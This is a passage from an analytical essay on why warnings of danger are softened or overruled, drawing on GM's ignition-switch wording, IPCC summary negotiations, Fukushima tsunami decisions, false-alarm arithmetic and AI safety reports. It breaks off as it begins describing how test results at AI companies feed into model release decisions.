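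The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published a presentation GM used to train engineers in 2008, which listed 69 words and phrases to avoid, according to The Hill's *GM to staff*. Many were lurid, such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included "safety" and "dangerous". Fox Business' *GM to engineers* reports that GM told staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", and "condition" instead of "problem". GM explained in the presentation that "defect" could count as a legal admission, as Design Engineering's *The 68 words GM engineers shouldn’t use* notes, and asked staff to imagine their words in a major newspaper.

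Part of GM's guidance was good advice. CNNMoney (2014) quotes an example of the style GM wanted, in which an engineer reports that windscreen wipers ran for 3 to 4 seconds and then stopped for 7 to 8 minutes. A manager can learn much more from that than from "deathtrap". But a factual description of a part leaves out what might happen to the driver, and the guidance discouraged the words an engineer would normally use to explain that.

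Two of the discouraged words, "safety" and "defect", also had legal consequences. Under US law, a manufacturer must notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. An engineer who wrote "condition" instead of "defect" avoided the legal term for a fault that the company must report.

GM already avoided such words before the presentation. In December 2005 the company sent dealers and the regulator a service bulletin about the switch. The first draft said the cars could "stall", but GM's product investigators removed the word. The published version said that a driver might "inadvertently turn off the ignition" because the key turned too easily. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) takes this from the report of Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate. The manager who drafted the bulletin told him that "stall"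 was a "hot" word because it might suggest that the company should recall the cars instead of issuing a bulletin. The published wording still described the hazard, but readers would have had to work out how severe it was.

Mild labels influenced GM's own decisions too. Valukas found that staff classed the stalling as an annoyance to customers. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes his conclusion that the problem then received less attention. Employees told him the company gave them two messages, that cost was irrelevant when safety was at issue and that cost was everything. The label on a fault therefore helped determine which message applied. A 2009 presentation prepared for the chief executive described a change to the key only as a way to reduce warranty costs and did not mention airbags, accidents or deaths.

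The mild wording was partly a disguise, but it also reflected what GM's engineers believed. They thought a driver could steer a stalled car to the side of the road, and for years they did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags. People who think a fault is minor will describe it mildly even without guidance from lawyers. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, attacked this explanation in a letter to Valukas. It said the idea that stalling is not a safety defect was a strawman argument.

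Vague wording does not explain the last part of the delay either. In September 2012 a GM engineer wrote plainly in an e-mail that a driver's knee could turn off the ignition and that the airbags would then not deploy. Friedman (2014), then the regulator's acting head, said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* that senior executives received detailed briefings at about that time. The executives had a clear warning but were slow to act on it, and GM did not decide to report the defect until 31 January 2014.

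In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of May 2014, GM admitted that it had reported the defect late and agreed to pay $35 million, the largest penalty the law allowed. It also promised that its training would expressly disavow "statements diluting the safety message". GM said its culture had changed since 2008 and that it now encouraged staff to speak up. Friedman argued that the old guidance had kept engineers from using words they needed to alert their superiors. NHTSA did not show how often the guidance had led engineers to tone down reports, and the 2005 bulletin remains the clearest example of an edit that made this warning milder.

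### Catastrophe as a risk to investors

Fear of lawsuits can also encourage a company to mention a danger. A company that offers shares to the US public must tell buyers about the main risks, and they may sue if it leaves out something important. In its share-offering documents, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, describes catastrophic risk from AI as a risk to investors.

This disclosure puts the hazard on record in a document that Anthropic has strong legal reasons to get right. It is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is, because lawyers have reason to list remote dangers as well as probable ones, and such disclosures don't normally give odds. They are also written for people deciding whether to buy shares. These readers learn that a catastrophe could reduce the value of an investment, which is only a small part of how severe it would be, and the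 only action suggested to them is not to invest.

### How governments approve climate summaries

When many governments have to agree on a text, vague wording may be the only wording they can all accept. Governments negotiate the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read. They first decide what a report should cover. Scientists then write successive drafts, outside experts and later anyone else may comment on them, and editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment. Delegates from the member governments then meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until all of them agree.

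*Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* recounts the climate scientist Michael Mann's description of a dispute over one word in the 1995 summary. Scientists wanted to call the human influence on the climate "appreciable", but delegates from major oil-exporting countries objected. After two days the meeting settled on "discernible", a weaker word, because an influence can be large enough to detect without being large enough to matter.

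Governments have also resisted whole ideas. In 2013 scientists wanted the summary to explain that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, which implies a fixed budget for future emissions. According to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. The meeting did approve it, reportedly as the last part of the summary. The scientists had expected opposition and had prepared for it when they wrote the underlying chapter.

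Scientists may soften their text before the delegates see it. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of a lead author of the health chapter, suggests that authors avoid clear statements in response to critical comments. Disputes over language also arise when governments plan future reports. In *Delays and Disagreements*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Merner (2025) reported seeing scientific language weakened at a planning meeting in Hangzhou that year.

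These accounts come mostly from scientists and observers who cared about the outcome, and people remember a dispute over one word better than a hundred routine edits. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) is more systematic, using text analysis to compare drafts and final versions of eight summaries. In the one summary it follows through every stage, most changes came before the delegates met, when the authors were working on clarity and rigour. Changes at the meeting were more often about policy relevance, fuller lists of examples and nuances of expert judgement. The process usually made the text longer, although Carnegie Science, where the researchers worked, says that politically sensitive passages might become shorter. This kind of count can miss a single changed adjective that matters a great deal.

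More recent evidence suggests the opposite. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, by Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the panel's six major reports, published between 1990 and 2023, and from newspaper and other media coverage of them. It found that the policymaker summaries leaned towards the more severe end of what the longer technical summaries said, while staying within the scientific ranges. For example, if a technical summary gave a range of possible harm, the policymaker summary tended to emphasise the upper part. Media coverage leaned further in the same direction.

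Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* describes how the models scored each pair from −2 to +2, with positive scores for a more severe version. The average shift in the policymaker summaries was modest, between 4 and 13 percent of the maximum, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. Pielke, a critic of the panel, thinks this refutes the view that climate scientists habitually understate their findings. The comparison can't show that, because it starts with the technical summary and would miss any earlier caution by scientists. Using matching pairs also leaves out any finding that the negotiators deleted. And since both the authors and the governments shape the policymaker summary, the scores can't be used to tell which of them made it more severe.

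Line-by-line approval therefore weakens some statements, but the evidence does not show that it makes the summaries milder overall.

Defenders of the process say that once governments have approved every line, they have accepted the findings as definitive, and a minister will find it awkward to dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegate agreed to. Approval does not, however, commit a government to act on the hazard described. Chris Field, a former co-chair of one of the panel's working groups and a co-author of the text analysis, told Inside Climate News in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* that the approval process was "a little jewel". He valued it partly because it lets scientists find out whether governments understand their explanations.

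### A report that governments cannot edit

Governments chose a different arrangement for AI. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, they asked for a shared scientific assessment of the most capable AI systems. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supplied reviewers. All could comment on drafts, but the independent writers decided what to change. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility for the text.

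No government could therefore delay the report over its wording. But no government has endorsed that wording either, and the report carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of those that supported it. A minister who dislikes a finding can treat it as the opinion of some experts. The writers also deliberately make no policy recommendations, so the report contains no requested action.

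The 2026 summary was not negotiated, but its wording is still vague. It says it is "plausible" that AI progress will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Those three outcomes cover nearly everything that could happen, and "plausible" doesn't tell the reader which is most likely. The summary also says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted even though "could not rule out" fits a chance of one in two or one in 10,000.

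The second edition does try to be more specific than the first. It includes scenarios and forecasts based on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

Experts often have no reliable numbers to put in a warning about AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with few methods for giving scenarios a probability. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by listing the ways a reactor might fail and combining the odds of each, but nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail. New rules in the European Union and California call for risk assessments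 without specifying how companies should carry them out. The paper describes one method that would place each risk in a broad band and record the assumptions behind that placement.

Kent's rule is to call a danger "possible" when nobody can estimate its odds. He added that readers stop noticing the word if writers also use it for unimportant things.

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data could leave people exposed to serious harm. This is a fair description of the choice, but it leaves out which mistake would be worse and how much evidence would be enough, so ministers can quote it to support either acting or waiting.

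### Summit declarations and official names

Declarations at international summits are shorter than scientific reports, and governments negotiate them directly. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 referred to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 listed making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" among its priorities, alongside openness and inclusion. A reader could agree with that goal without believing that any severe danger exists. Britain and the United States did not sign the statement. The British government said, among other things, that it did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

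India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit, whereas the Bletchley meeting had been the AI Safety Summit. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power, though he also backed tests for dangerous capabilities. The change of emphasis may reflect what different hosts wanted to discuss, and it is not evidence that governments now thought the severe risks were smaller. The Bletchley wording did not give a likelihood or a deadline either.

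A government can also blur a warning, without changing its text, by renaming the thing it describes. In September 2026 the US government ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, and many of the gravest warnings are about those systems. If the term also covers a program that sorts job applications, an official who reads a warning about superintelligence may not know which kind of system it means. The term could also lose its force through routine use, as "catastrophe" did at NASA, or it could make ordinary software seem more dangerous than it is. The order is not evidence that the government meant to play down the risk, and it does not show how officials now read such warnings.

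## How decision-makers weigh a warning against cost, delay and false alarms

Suppose the engineer's memo about the dam reaches the minister with its "one in ten" estimate and deadline intact. The minister may still refuse to lower the reservoir because other departments want the same money, a second engineer disagrees, or last year's warning about a different dam was a false alarm. Any of these can be a good reason to overrule a warning, but decision-makers have also used them as excuses.

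### The cost-loss rule

The simplest test compares the price of a precaution with the damage it would prevent on average. A decision-maker should act if:

probability of the harm × loss if it happens > cost of acting

This is the same as acting whenever the probability is greater than the cost divided by the loss.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut the power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. A few years earlier, some specialists at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had proposed structures to protect it. By one estimate these would have cost about $50 million, while the accident may eventually cost more than $200 billion. On those figures, the structures were worth building if the chance of such an accident during the plant's remaining life was higher than 1 in 4,000, the ratio of the two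 costs.

The chance of a tsunami overwhelming the Fukushima plant was probably above the threshold of 1 in 4,000. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) describes layers of sediment which suggest that massive tsunamis flooded the region about once every thousand years. At that rate, the chance of another one passes 1 in 4,000 after three months. Even if only one in ten would have overwhelmed the plant, the chance would pass the threshold in two and a half years.

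The calculation leaves out a good deal, however, and the threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| Defences cost $50 million and always work | 1 in 4,000 |
| Defences cost $50 million and work half the time | 1 in 2,000 |
| Defences cost $1.3 billion and always work | 1 in 154 |
| Defences cost $1.3 billion and work half the time | 1 in 77 |
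| Defences cost $50 million and always work, but the company would bear only $10 billion of the loss | 1 in 200 |

After the Fukushima accident, the owner of Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant planned to spend about $1.3 billion on a seawall and other measures, according to *Japan's Hamaoka atomic plant to build huge seawall* (2011). Acton and Hibbs suggest cheaper protection, such as moving the emergency generators uphill or putting them in watertight rooms. They note that France improved flood protection at all 19 of its nuclear power stations for €110 million. A manager who considers only the cost of a seawall may reject a warning that would have justified these cheaper measures.

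Even an expensive defence may fail. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) report in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that the breakwater at the port of Kamaishi, which cost nearly $1.5 billion, largely crumpled in the 2011 tsunami.

The last row of the table shows why a company and a government can apply the same rule and reach different decisions. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the public bears the rest of a very large loss. The precaution therefore looks less worthwhile to the company than to everyone else.

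The rule also ignores the option of waiting for a study, which decision-makers usually have. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000 a year, each year of waiting costs $200 million in expected damage, four times the $50 million price of the cheaper defences. Waiting three years for a study would therefore cost $600 million in expected damage. That might be acceptable if the study had a good chance of showing that a $1.3 billion wall was unnecessary, but it would make no sense to wait that long before spending $50 million.

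### What TEPCO's engineers calculated

According to TEPCO's own history of the issue, a Japanese government earthquake assessment body said in 2002 that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along a long stretch of ocean trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO's existing calculations assumed that no such earthquake would occur there. The plant's official allowance was for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. Its seawater pumps stood 4 metres above sea level and its main buildings at 10 metres.

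*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) reconstructs much of what happened next inside the company from the records of a criminal trial of three former TEPCO executives, which began in 2017. In 2006 the regulator told power companies to check their plants against new earthquake rules, which also covered tsunamis. TEPCO's civil engineers decided in late 2007 to use the government's assessment, and in spring 2008 a subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. The engineers began studying seawalls and breakwaters.

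The engineers took the figure to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, in June. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO worker*, one of them testified that Muto first had them look into the permits for a seawall. On 31 July he told them that TEPCO would not adopt the figure for now. It would ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the government's assessment and keep using the old tsunami height until the results came in. Makoto Takao, who managed the group, told the court that he "lost heart". His colleague Toshimichi Kaneto expected the study to confirm that the plant needed protection, and another manager saw the decision as "buying time". In 2009 the engineers proposed a team from several departments to work on defences, but the company turned that down too.

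Muto therefore received the warning with its severity and requested action intact, and overruled it, at least for the time being. The warning's weakness was that the 15.7-metre figure estimated the wave if a large earthquake struck off Fukushima, but not how likely such an earthquake was. Two managers between the engineers and Muto also doubted the figure. One told prosecutors that he was very uncomfortable with it and thought it unrealistic to build defences against such a wave. The other, Masao Yoshida, told investigators that academics calling something possible did not make it a basis for design.

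TEPCO later defended the decision on similar grounds. Its spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the calculation was a trial that assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of where the wave would start. The engineers had taken the source of an 1896 tsunami from further north and placed it off Fukushima, where no such tsunami had been recorded. TEPCO also argued that experts disagreed about how to estimate the earthquake. But *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant* reports that TEPCO had called measures against a higher tsunami "indispensable" in an internal document from 2008.

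TEPCO was worried about cost too, and not only the price of concrete. In a 2012 report on its own failings, the company admitted to a "latent fear" that it would have to shut plants down until it had installed new protection against severe accidents. Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012) reports that it also feared visible safety work would alarm local residents and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. If managers counted a long shutdown as part of the cost of acting, the $50 million estimate greatly understates the cost they had in mind.

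The regulator received a much weaker warning than Muto did. In September 2009 TEPCO told an official orally that a tsunami of more than 6 metres could hit the plant, according to *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11*. The statement was accurate, but it suggested a wave slightly above the official allowance, whereas the highest wave the company had calculated would have flooded the ground around the reactors. The official did not ask for any defences. TEPCO handed over its calculations in writing on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

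### Was it reasonable to wait?

The Japan Times (2018) reported that Muto told the court he had not intended to buy time, and that re-examining the estimate was "an appropriate procedure" because the data behind it lacked credibility. Ichiro Takekuro, another executive on trial, called it "natural" to put defences on hold while consulting experts, according to The Mainichi's *Putting tsunami countermeasures on hold at Fukushima nuke plant ‘natural’* (2018).

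Seeking a second opinion on a surprising figure is sensible, but doing nothing in the meantime is harder to defend. ICSF notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency found TEPCO took no interim measures while the studies continued. The company did not plan to revise its official tsunami height until October 2012, more than four years after the calculation, according to *TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown*.

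Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the executives should have acted. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court found the government's assessment "scientifically credible" and ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen. A higher court reversed this in June 2025, ruling that the assessment was not a sufficient basis for action, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The Supreme Court has also upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro because it found that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size, Newsday reports. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders who sued, objected that nobody can yet predict earthquakes or tsunamis, so by this reasoning no executive could ever be liable for neglecting them. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*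 quotes him calling the 2025 ruling "logically flawed".

The cost-loss rule sets a much lower threshold for action than foreseeability does. Few people would call an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance foreseeable in the everyday sense, but that chance is four times the cost-loss threshold for a $50 million defence. An executive can therefore make a poor decision without being legally at fault.

Another dispute is over whether defences would have worked. In September 2026 a court in Osaka rejected evacuees' claims against the government on the grounds that regulating TEPCO would hardly have prevented the accident, according to the Xinhua report *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (Zhang, 2026). Two nearby plants suggest otherwise. At Tokai-2, the owner had built a wall around the seawater pumps but was still sealing the gaps around its pipes when the tsunami arrived. Water entered the unsealed pump pit and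 disabled one emergency generator, but the sealed pit stayed dry, which kept two others running. The Onagawa plant met a tsunami about as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi and survived almost undamaged. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, its owner had allowed for 13.6 metres, compared with 6.1 metres in TEPCO's last estimate before the accident.

### How often a warning can be wrong and still deserve action

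Decision-makers who receive many warnings know that most will be mistaken. Suppose a ministry has listed 10,000 suspected hazards and 1 percent are real, meaning that they will cause a disaster unless someone acts. Inspectors warn about 80 percent of the real hazards and 10 percent of the others.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No real hazard | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
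| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 warnings, or about 7.5 percent, are correct. The inspectors are quite good at their job, but harmless cases are so common that a small error rate among them produces most of the warnings. If an official acts on ten warnings, there is a 46 percent chance that all ten are false alarms, and the official may understandably conclude that the inspectors are alarmists.

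If 7.5% of warnings are correct, acting on a warning is still the right choice when the possible loss is more than about 13 times the cost of acting (1 / 0.075). In the dam example, a $2 million repair prevents $500 million of damage if the warning is correct, which is 250 times its cost. Repairing every dam with a warning would cost $2.14 billion, of which $1.98 billion would be wasted, and would prevent $40 billion of damage.

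The absence of a warning is also informative. Only 20 of the 8,930 hazards without a warning are real, or about 1 in 450. The ministry should therefore not repair those dams, since a repair is worthwhile only if the chance that the hazard is real is above 1 in 250. If a loss were more than about 450 times the cost of preventing it, the ministry should take the precaution with or without a warning.

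A cheap second check can reduce the waste from false alarms. If another inspector with the same error rates examines the 1,070 cases independently, 163 warnings remain, of which 64 (39 percent) are correct. But the second inspector also dismisses 16 real hazards, and the check takes time. The check adds little if the second inspector relies on the first one's data or already knows the first one's conclusion.

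These figures are invented, and real organisations seldom know their own. Once a suspect chain has been replaced, nobody finds out whether it would have snapped, so a hazard that was fixed looks the same as one that was never real. An official may therefore count successful precautions as false alarms, and trust inspectors less as they prevent more accidents.

False alarms also do harm that the calculation omits. Durodié argues in *Do Warnings Work?* that people tire of warnings in general rather than of any particular one. When a vaccine against swine flu became available in 2009, health workers led the refusal to take it. Durodié thinks their own experience of the virus had hardened them against officials who said that all of humanity was under threat. He also recalls a 2002 speech in which Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said that he constantly received intelligence about possible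 attacks, only some of it reliable. Blair warned that shutting places down after every general warning would do the terrorists' job for them.

### Pandemic planning in Britain

A decision-maker may accept that a warning is right and still assign the money or staff needed to act on it to other work. British officials had long treated pandemic influenza as one of the gravest risks facing the country. In October 2016, a government exercise called Cygnus showed that Britain was not ready for a severe outbreak. The government had still not finished acting on many of the exercise's 22 lessons when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

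In *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry identified Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, as one reason some pandemic planning slowed or stopped. Yellowhammer had taken over staff who were working on the pandemic plans. Some ministers told the inquiry that it had also helped, by training officials to handle a crisis.

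There was a case for moving the staff, because only the no-deal exit had a date. Suppose, using invented figures, that a planning team could reduce the damage from either a no-deal exit or a pandemic by a fifth. If a no-deal exit has a 50 percent chance of happening this year and would cost £10 billion, the team's work on it is worth £1 billion. If a pandemic has a 2 percent chance and would cost £400 billion, work on that is worth £1.6 billion. On these figures the team should work on the pandemic, but a minister who postpones that work for a year has a 98 percent chance of seeing no pandemic in that year. Ministers can postpone it every year for the same reason, so the work may never get done.

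Ministers had accepted a warning about pandemics, but Hallett also found that the government had prepared for the wrong one. It planned mainly for influenza and for coping with large numbers of deaths, and gave too little attention to preventing the spread of a different disease. Scientific advisers did not have enough freedom to express dissenting views, and groupthink often weakened their advice to ministers, who did not challenge it enough. Hallett recommended bringing in outsiders, known as "red teams", to challenge the plans.

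### What makes a warning easy to dismiss

Richard Clarke, the White House's chief counter-terrorism adviser before the attacks of September 2001, had warned about al-Qaeda. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* describes a talk in which he gave several reasons why leaders ignore experts. One is "first occurrence syndrome", in which people dismiss a possible disaster because nothing like it has happened in their memory. TEPCO gave much the same reason for doubting that a great tsunami could originate off the coast of Fukushima.

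Like the shuttle's safe flights before Challenger, a few decades without a great tsunami are weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a great tsunami is 1 in 1,000 each year, there is a 96 percent chance that 40 years will pass without one.

Leaders also ask who else agrees. This is reasonable when several experts have examined the evidence independently. But few people may have studied a new hazard, and others may doubt the warning only because they haven't looked at the evidence. Clarke's test is whether the person giving the warning has shown the data to other experts and asked them to prove the warning wrong.

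Shared responsibility makes it easier to do nothing about a warning. Clarke said that a data scientist repeatedly told the credit-reporting company Equifax that hackers could break in, but several people shared the job of acting on this. People also have a motive to doubt a hazard if they oppose the measures needed to address it, such as higher taxes or new regulations.

Finally, the person giving the warning may be hard to like. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counter-intelligence who spoke at the same event, said that many such people "have a special talent for burning bridges". Some may have become abrasive because nobody listened, but a busy executive sees only that they are abrasive.

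Researchers who study failing software projects have tested how the messenger affects whether a warning is heeded. They call a decision-maker's failure to heed a report of trouble the "deaf effect", the counterpart of the MUM effect, which is people's reluctance to report bad news. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to continue a troubled project. They were more willing to continue when the person who reported the problem had little credibility. *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports that people paid more attention to a messenger they saw as a partner than to one they saw as an opponent.

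The participants in these experiments were not risking their own money or careers, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in a real company. But the findings suggest that auditors and safety staff may look like opponents because of the same independence that frees them to report bad news.

### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

Clarke and R. P. Eddy tried to turn such observations into a method in *Warnings* (2017). They studied experts who had correctly predicted disasters and been ignored. They call these experts Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. From these cases they drew up 24 criteria, which they call the Cassandra Coefficient. Clarke summarises it in *Cultivating Cassandras* in The Pennsylvania Gazette.

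| What they examine | Examples of features that count in a warning's favour |
|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before, and there is still something to be done about it |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible, or the remedy offends their ideology |
| The person warning | A proven expert who relies on data, feels personally responsible and may have an off-putting personality |
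| The critics | They have a professional stake in the warning being wrong, or say that now is not the time |

Many of these features explain why people ignored a correct warning, but that does not make them evidence that a warning is correct. Cranks also predict unprecedented events, annoy people and meet resistance from professionals. A feature is useful only if it is more common among people who are right than among people who are wrong. If 60 percent of correct warners are abrasive and 60 percent of mistaken ones are too, abrasiveness does not help a decision-maker judge a warning. Clarke and Eddy's historical cases can provide the percentage for correct warners but not for mistaken ones.

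Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, by a blogger who invests for a living, applies the criteria to the financier Bernard Madoff's fraud, one of the book's cases. The person who gave the warning scored high, the decision-makers scored in the middle, and the warning itself and the critics scored low. The blogger concluded that the method would have given this warning fairly low priority, even though it was correct. For other warnings, the method mostly produced a "firm 'maybe'".

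The reviewer also points out that the expert in the book who correctly predicted the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008 was one of thousands of equally competent people warning about one company or another. An investor who heeded all of them could hardly own any shares. The reviewer did find one of Clarke and Eddy's proposals cheap enough to be worth trying, a small White House office that would look for disasters no department was working on.

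### A low bar for extreme harms

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. This follows from the cost-loss rule, in which a loss ten times larger lowers the probability needed to justify acting to a tenth.

Price borrows an example from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Hospital emergency departments accept a very high rate of false alarms about heart attacks because sending a real case home could be fatal. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so serious. Both set the burden of proof according to how serious each mistake would be. If Muto had reasoned like the hospitals, he would have asked the engineers' critics to show that the tsunami could not happen.

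Price was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of AI threatening humanity's existence as fearmongering. He argues that leading AI scientists had raised the threat, that the editors had no comparable expertise to rule it out, and that the bar for setting aside such a warning should be extremely high. He doesn't try to show that the threat is real, but he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

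Price also discusses the objection known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the loss is large enough, anyone can win an argument by describing a bigger disaster. Someone who predicts a loss of $200 trillion can justify a $50 million precaution even if the probability is only 1 in 4 million, and nobody can tell whether a novel hazard has a probability of 1 in 4 million or 1 in 4 billion. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable and proposes relying on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

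That answer works better for AI than for warnings in general. It leaves the decision-maker to choose which experts to trust, and Price acknowledges major figures on both sides of the AI debate. Precautions can also do serious harm. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all 17 of its reactors, and Synolakis and Kânoğlu say the accident's effect on nuclear power substantially set back alternatives to fossil fuels.

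A low probability threshold is therefore easier to defend for investigating a warning than for adopting any particular remedy. Spending $1 million to find out whether a hazard is real can be justified at a much lower probability than spending $1 billion to remove it.

### The warnings that came to nothing

Almost all the evidence about ignored warnings comes from people who start with a disaster and look backwards. If each of the 100 real hazards in the false-alarm example caused a disaster, investigators would find that inspectors had warned about 80 of them, and would probably conclude that officials ignore good inspectors. They would not examine the 990 false warnings, so they could not tell that an official who ignored a warning was right more than nine times out of ten.

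In a comment on Clarke's article, Ralph Gonzalez wrote that he could start a blog for every major city and predict an economic crash in each one. A few of the predictions would come true, but nobody should hail him as a genius. Clarke and Eddy do discuss some failed warnings, including the "population bomb" prediction of worsening famines from the 1970s onwards and the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Bayesian Investor doubts that their advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes. It is also hard to judge whether the computer warning was wrong, because programmers spent years fixing the fault beforehand.

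*Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, is the classic account of how warnings look to the people who receive them. American intelligence had broken Japan's diplomatic code, and after the attack of December 1941 investigators found many intercepted messages that seemed to point to it. Wohlstetter called such messages signals, and the irrelevant or misleading material around them noise. One message asked Japan's consulate in Honolulu for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. In hindsight it looks like a clear warning, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports. Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had the relevant material but failed to anticipate the attack because it had too much irrelevant material as well.

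Commanders in Hawaii received warnings in late November 1941. The navy's message used the words "war warning", but the likely targets it named were in South-East Asia. The army's commander in Hawaii thought sabotage was the main danger, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them easily, which also made them easier to bomb. A clearer statement of where an attack might come would have helped more than stronger wording.

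Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the decision. Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) that people who learn how an event turned out think that outcome was more likely, and see the facts that pointed to it as more relevant. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this with a decision about flood protection in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). About three-quarters of the participants who had to decide in advance whether a city should pay for precautions thought a flood was too unlikely to justify them. Most of those who were told that the city had declined and a flood had followed judged the city negligent.

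The same doubt applies to Fukushima. Acton and Hibbs, who think the accident was preventable, concede that such warning signs are much easier to spot afterwards. Two months before the tsunami, the government's earthquake body repeated its forecast of a 99 percent chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off nearby Miyagi within 30 years. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0, which surprised seismologists. Nobody in 2008 even had the $200 billion loss figure used in the cost-loss calculation.

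Some of the evidence, however, predates the tsunami, so hindsight can't account for it. TEPCO's engineers calculated the 15.7-metre estimate and asked for defences nearly three years beforehand, and the owner of Tokai-2 had already begun building its wall when the tsunami struck. The rarity of correct warnings also doesn't show that officials are right to ignore them. In the false-alarm example, an official who dismissed every warning would be right 92.5 percent of the time but would allow $40 billion of damage to save about $2 billion.

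Judging whether organisations ignore too many warnings would require a record of every warning, including those that led to nothing. A ministry could log each warning about its dams with the engineer's estimate of the likelihood of harm. After some years, it could check whether about a tenth of the hazards rated at one in ten had caused harm, allowing for dams repaired in the meantime. This could work for common hazards such as rusted chains, but a tsunami that comes once in a thousand years is too rare to provide enough cases.

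## Warnings from staff to the leaders of AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have something like NASA's Flight Readiness Review. Staff test each new model for dangerous abilities, and senior people use the results to decide whether to release it. Staff have to raise any other concern, such as how safely the company runs the tests, by e-mail or in conversation, as they would in any other company. Most of the public evidence about both routes for warnings comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because its models have caused the most known incidents and many of its former staff have spoken out. Outsiders know much less about its competitors.

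### From a test result to a release decision

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which test results require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a model's ability to help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. A test result passes through four groups.

1. Evaluation staff test the model and compare its results with two thresholds, "High" and "Critical".
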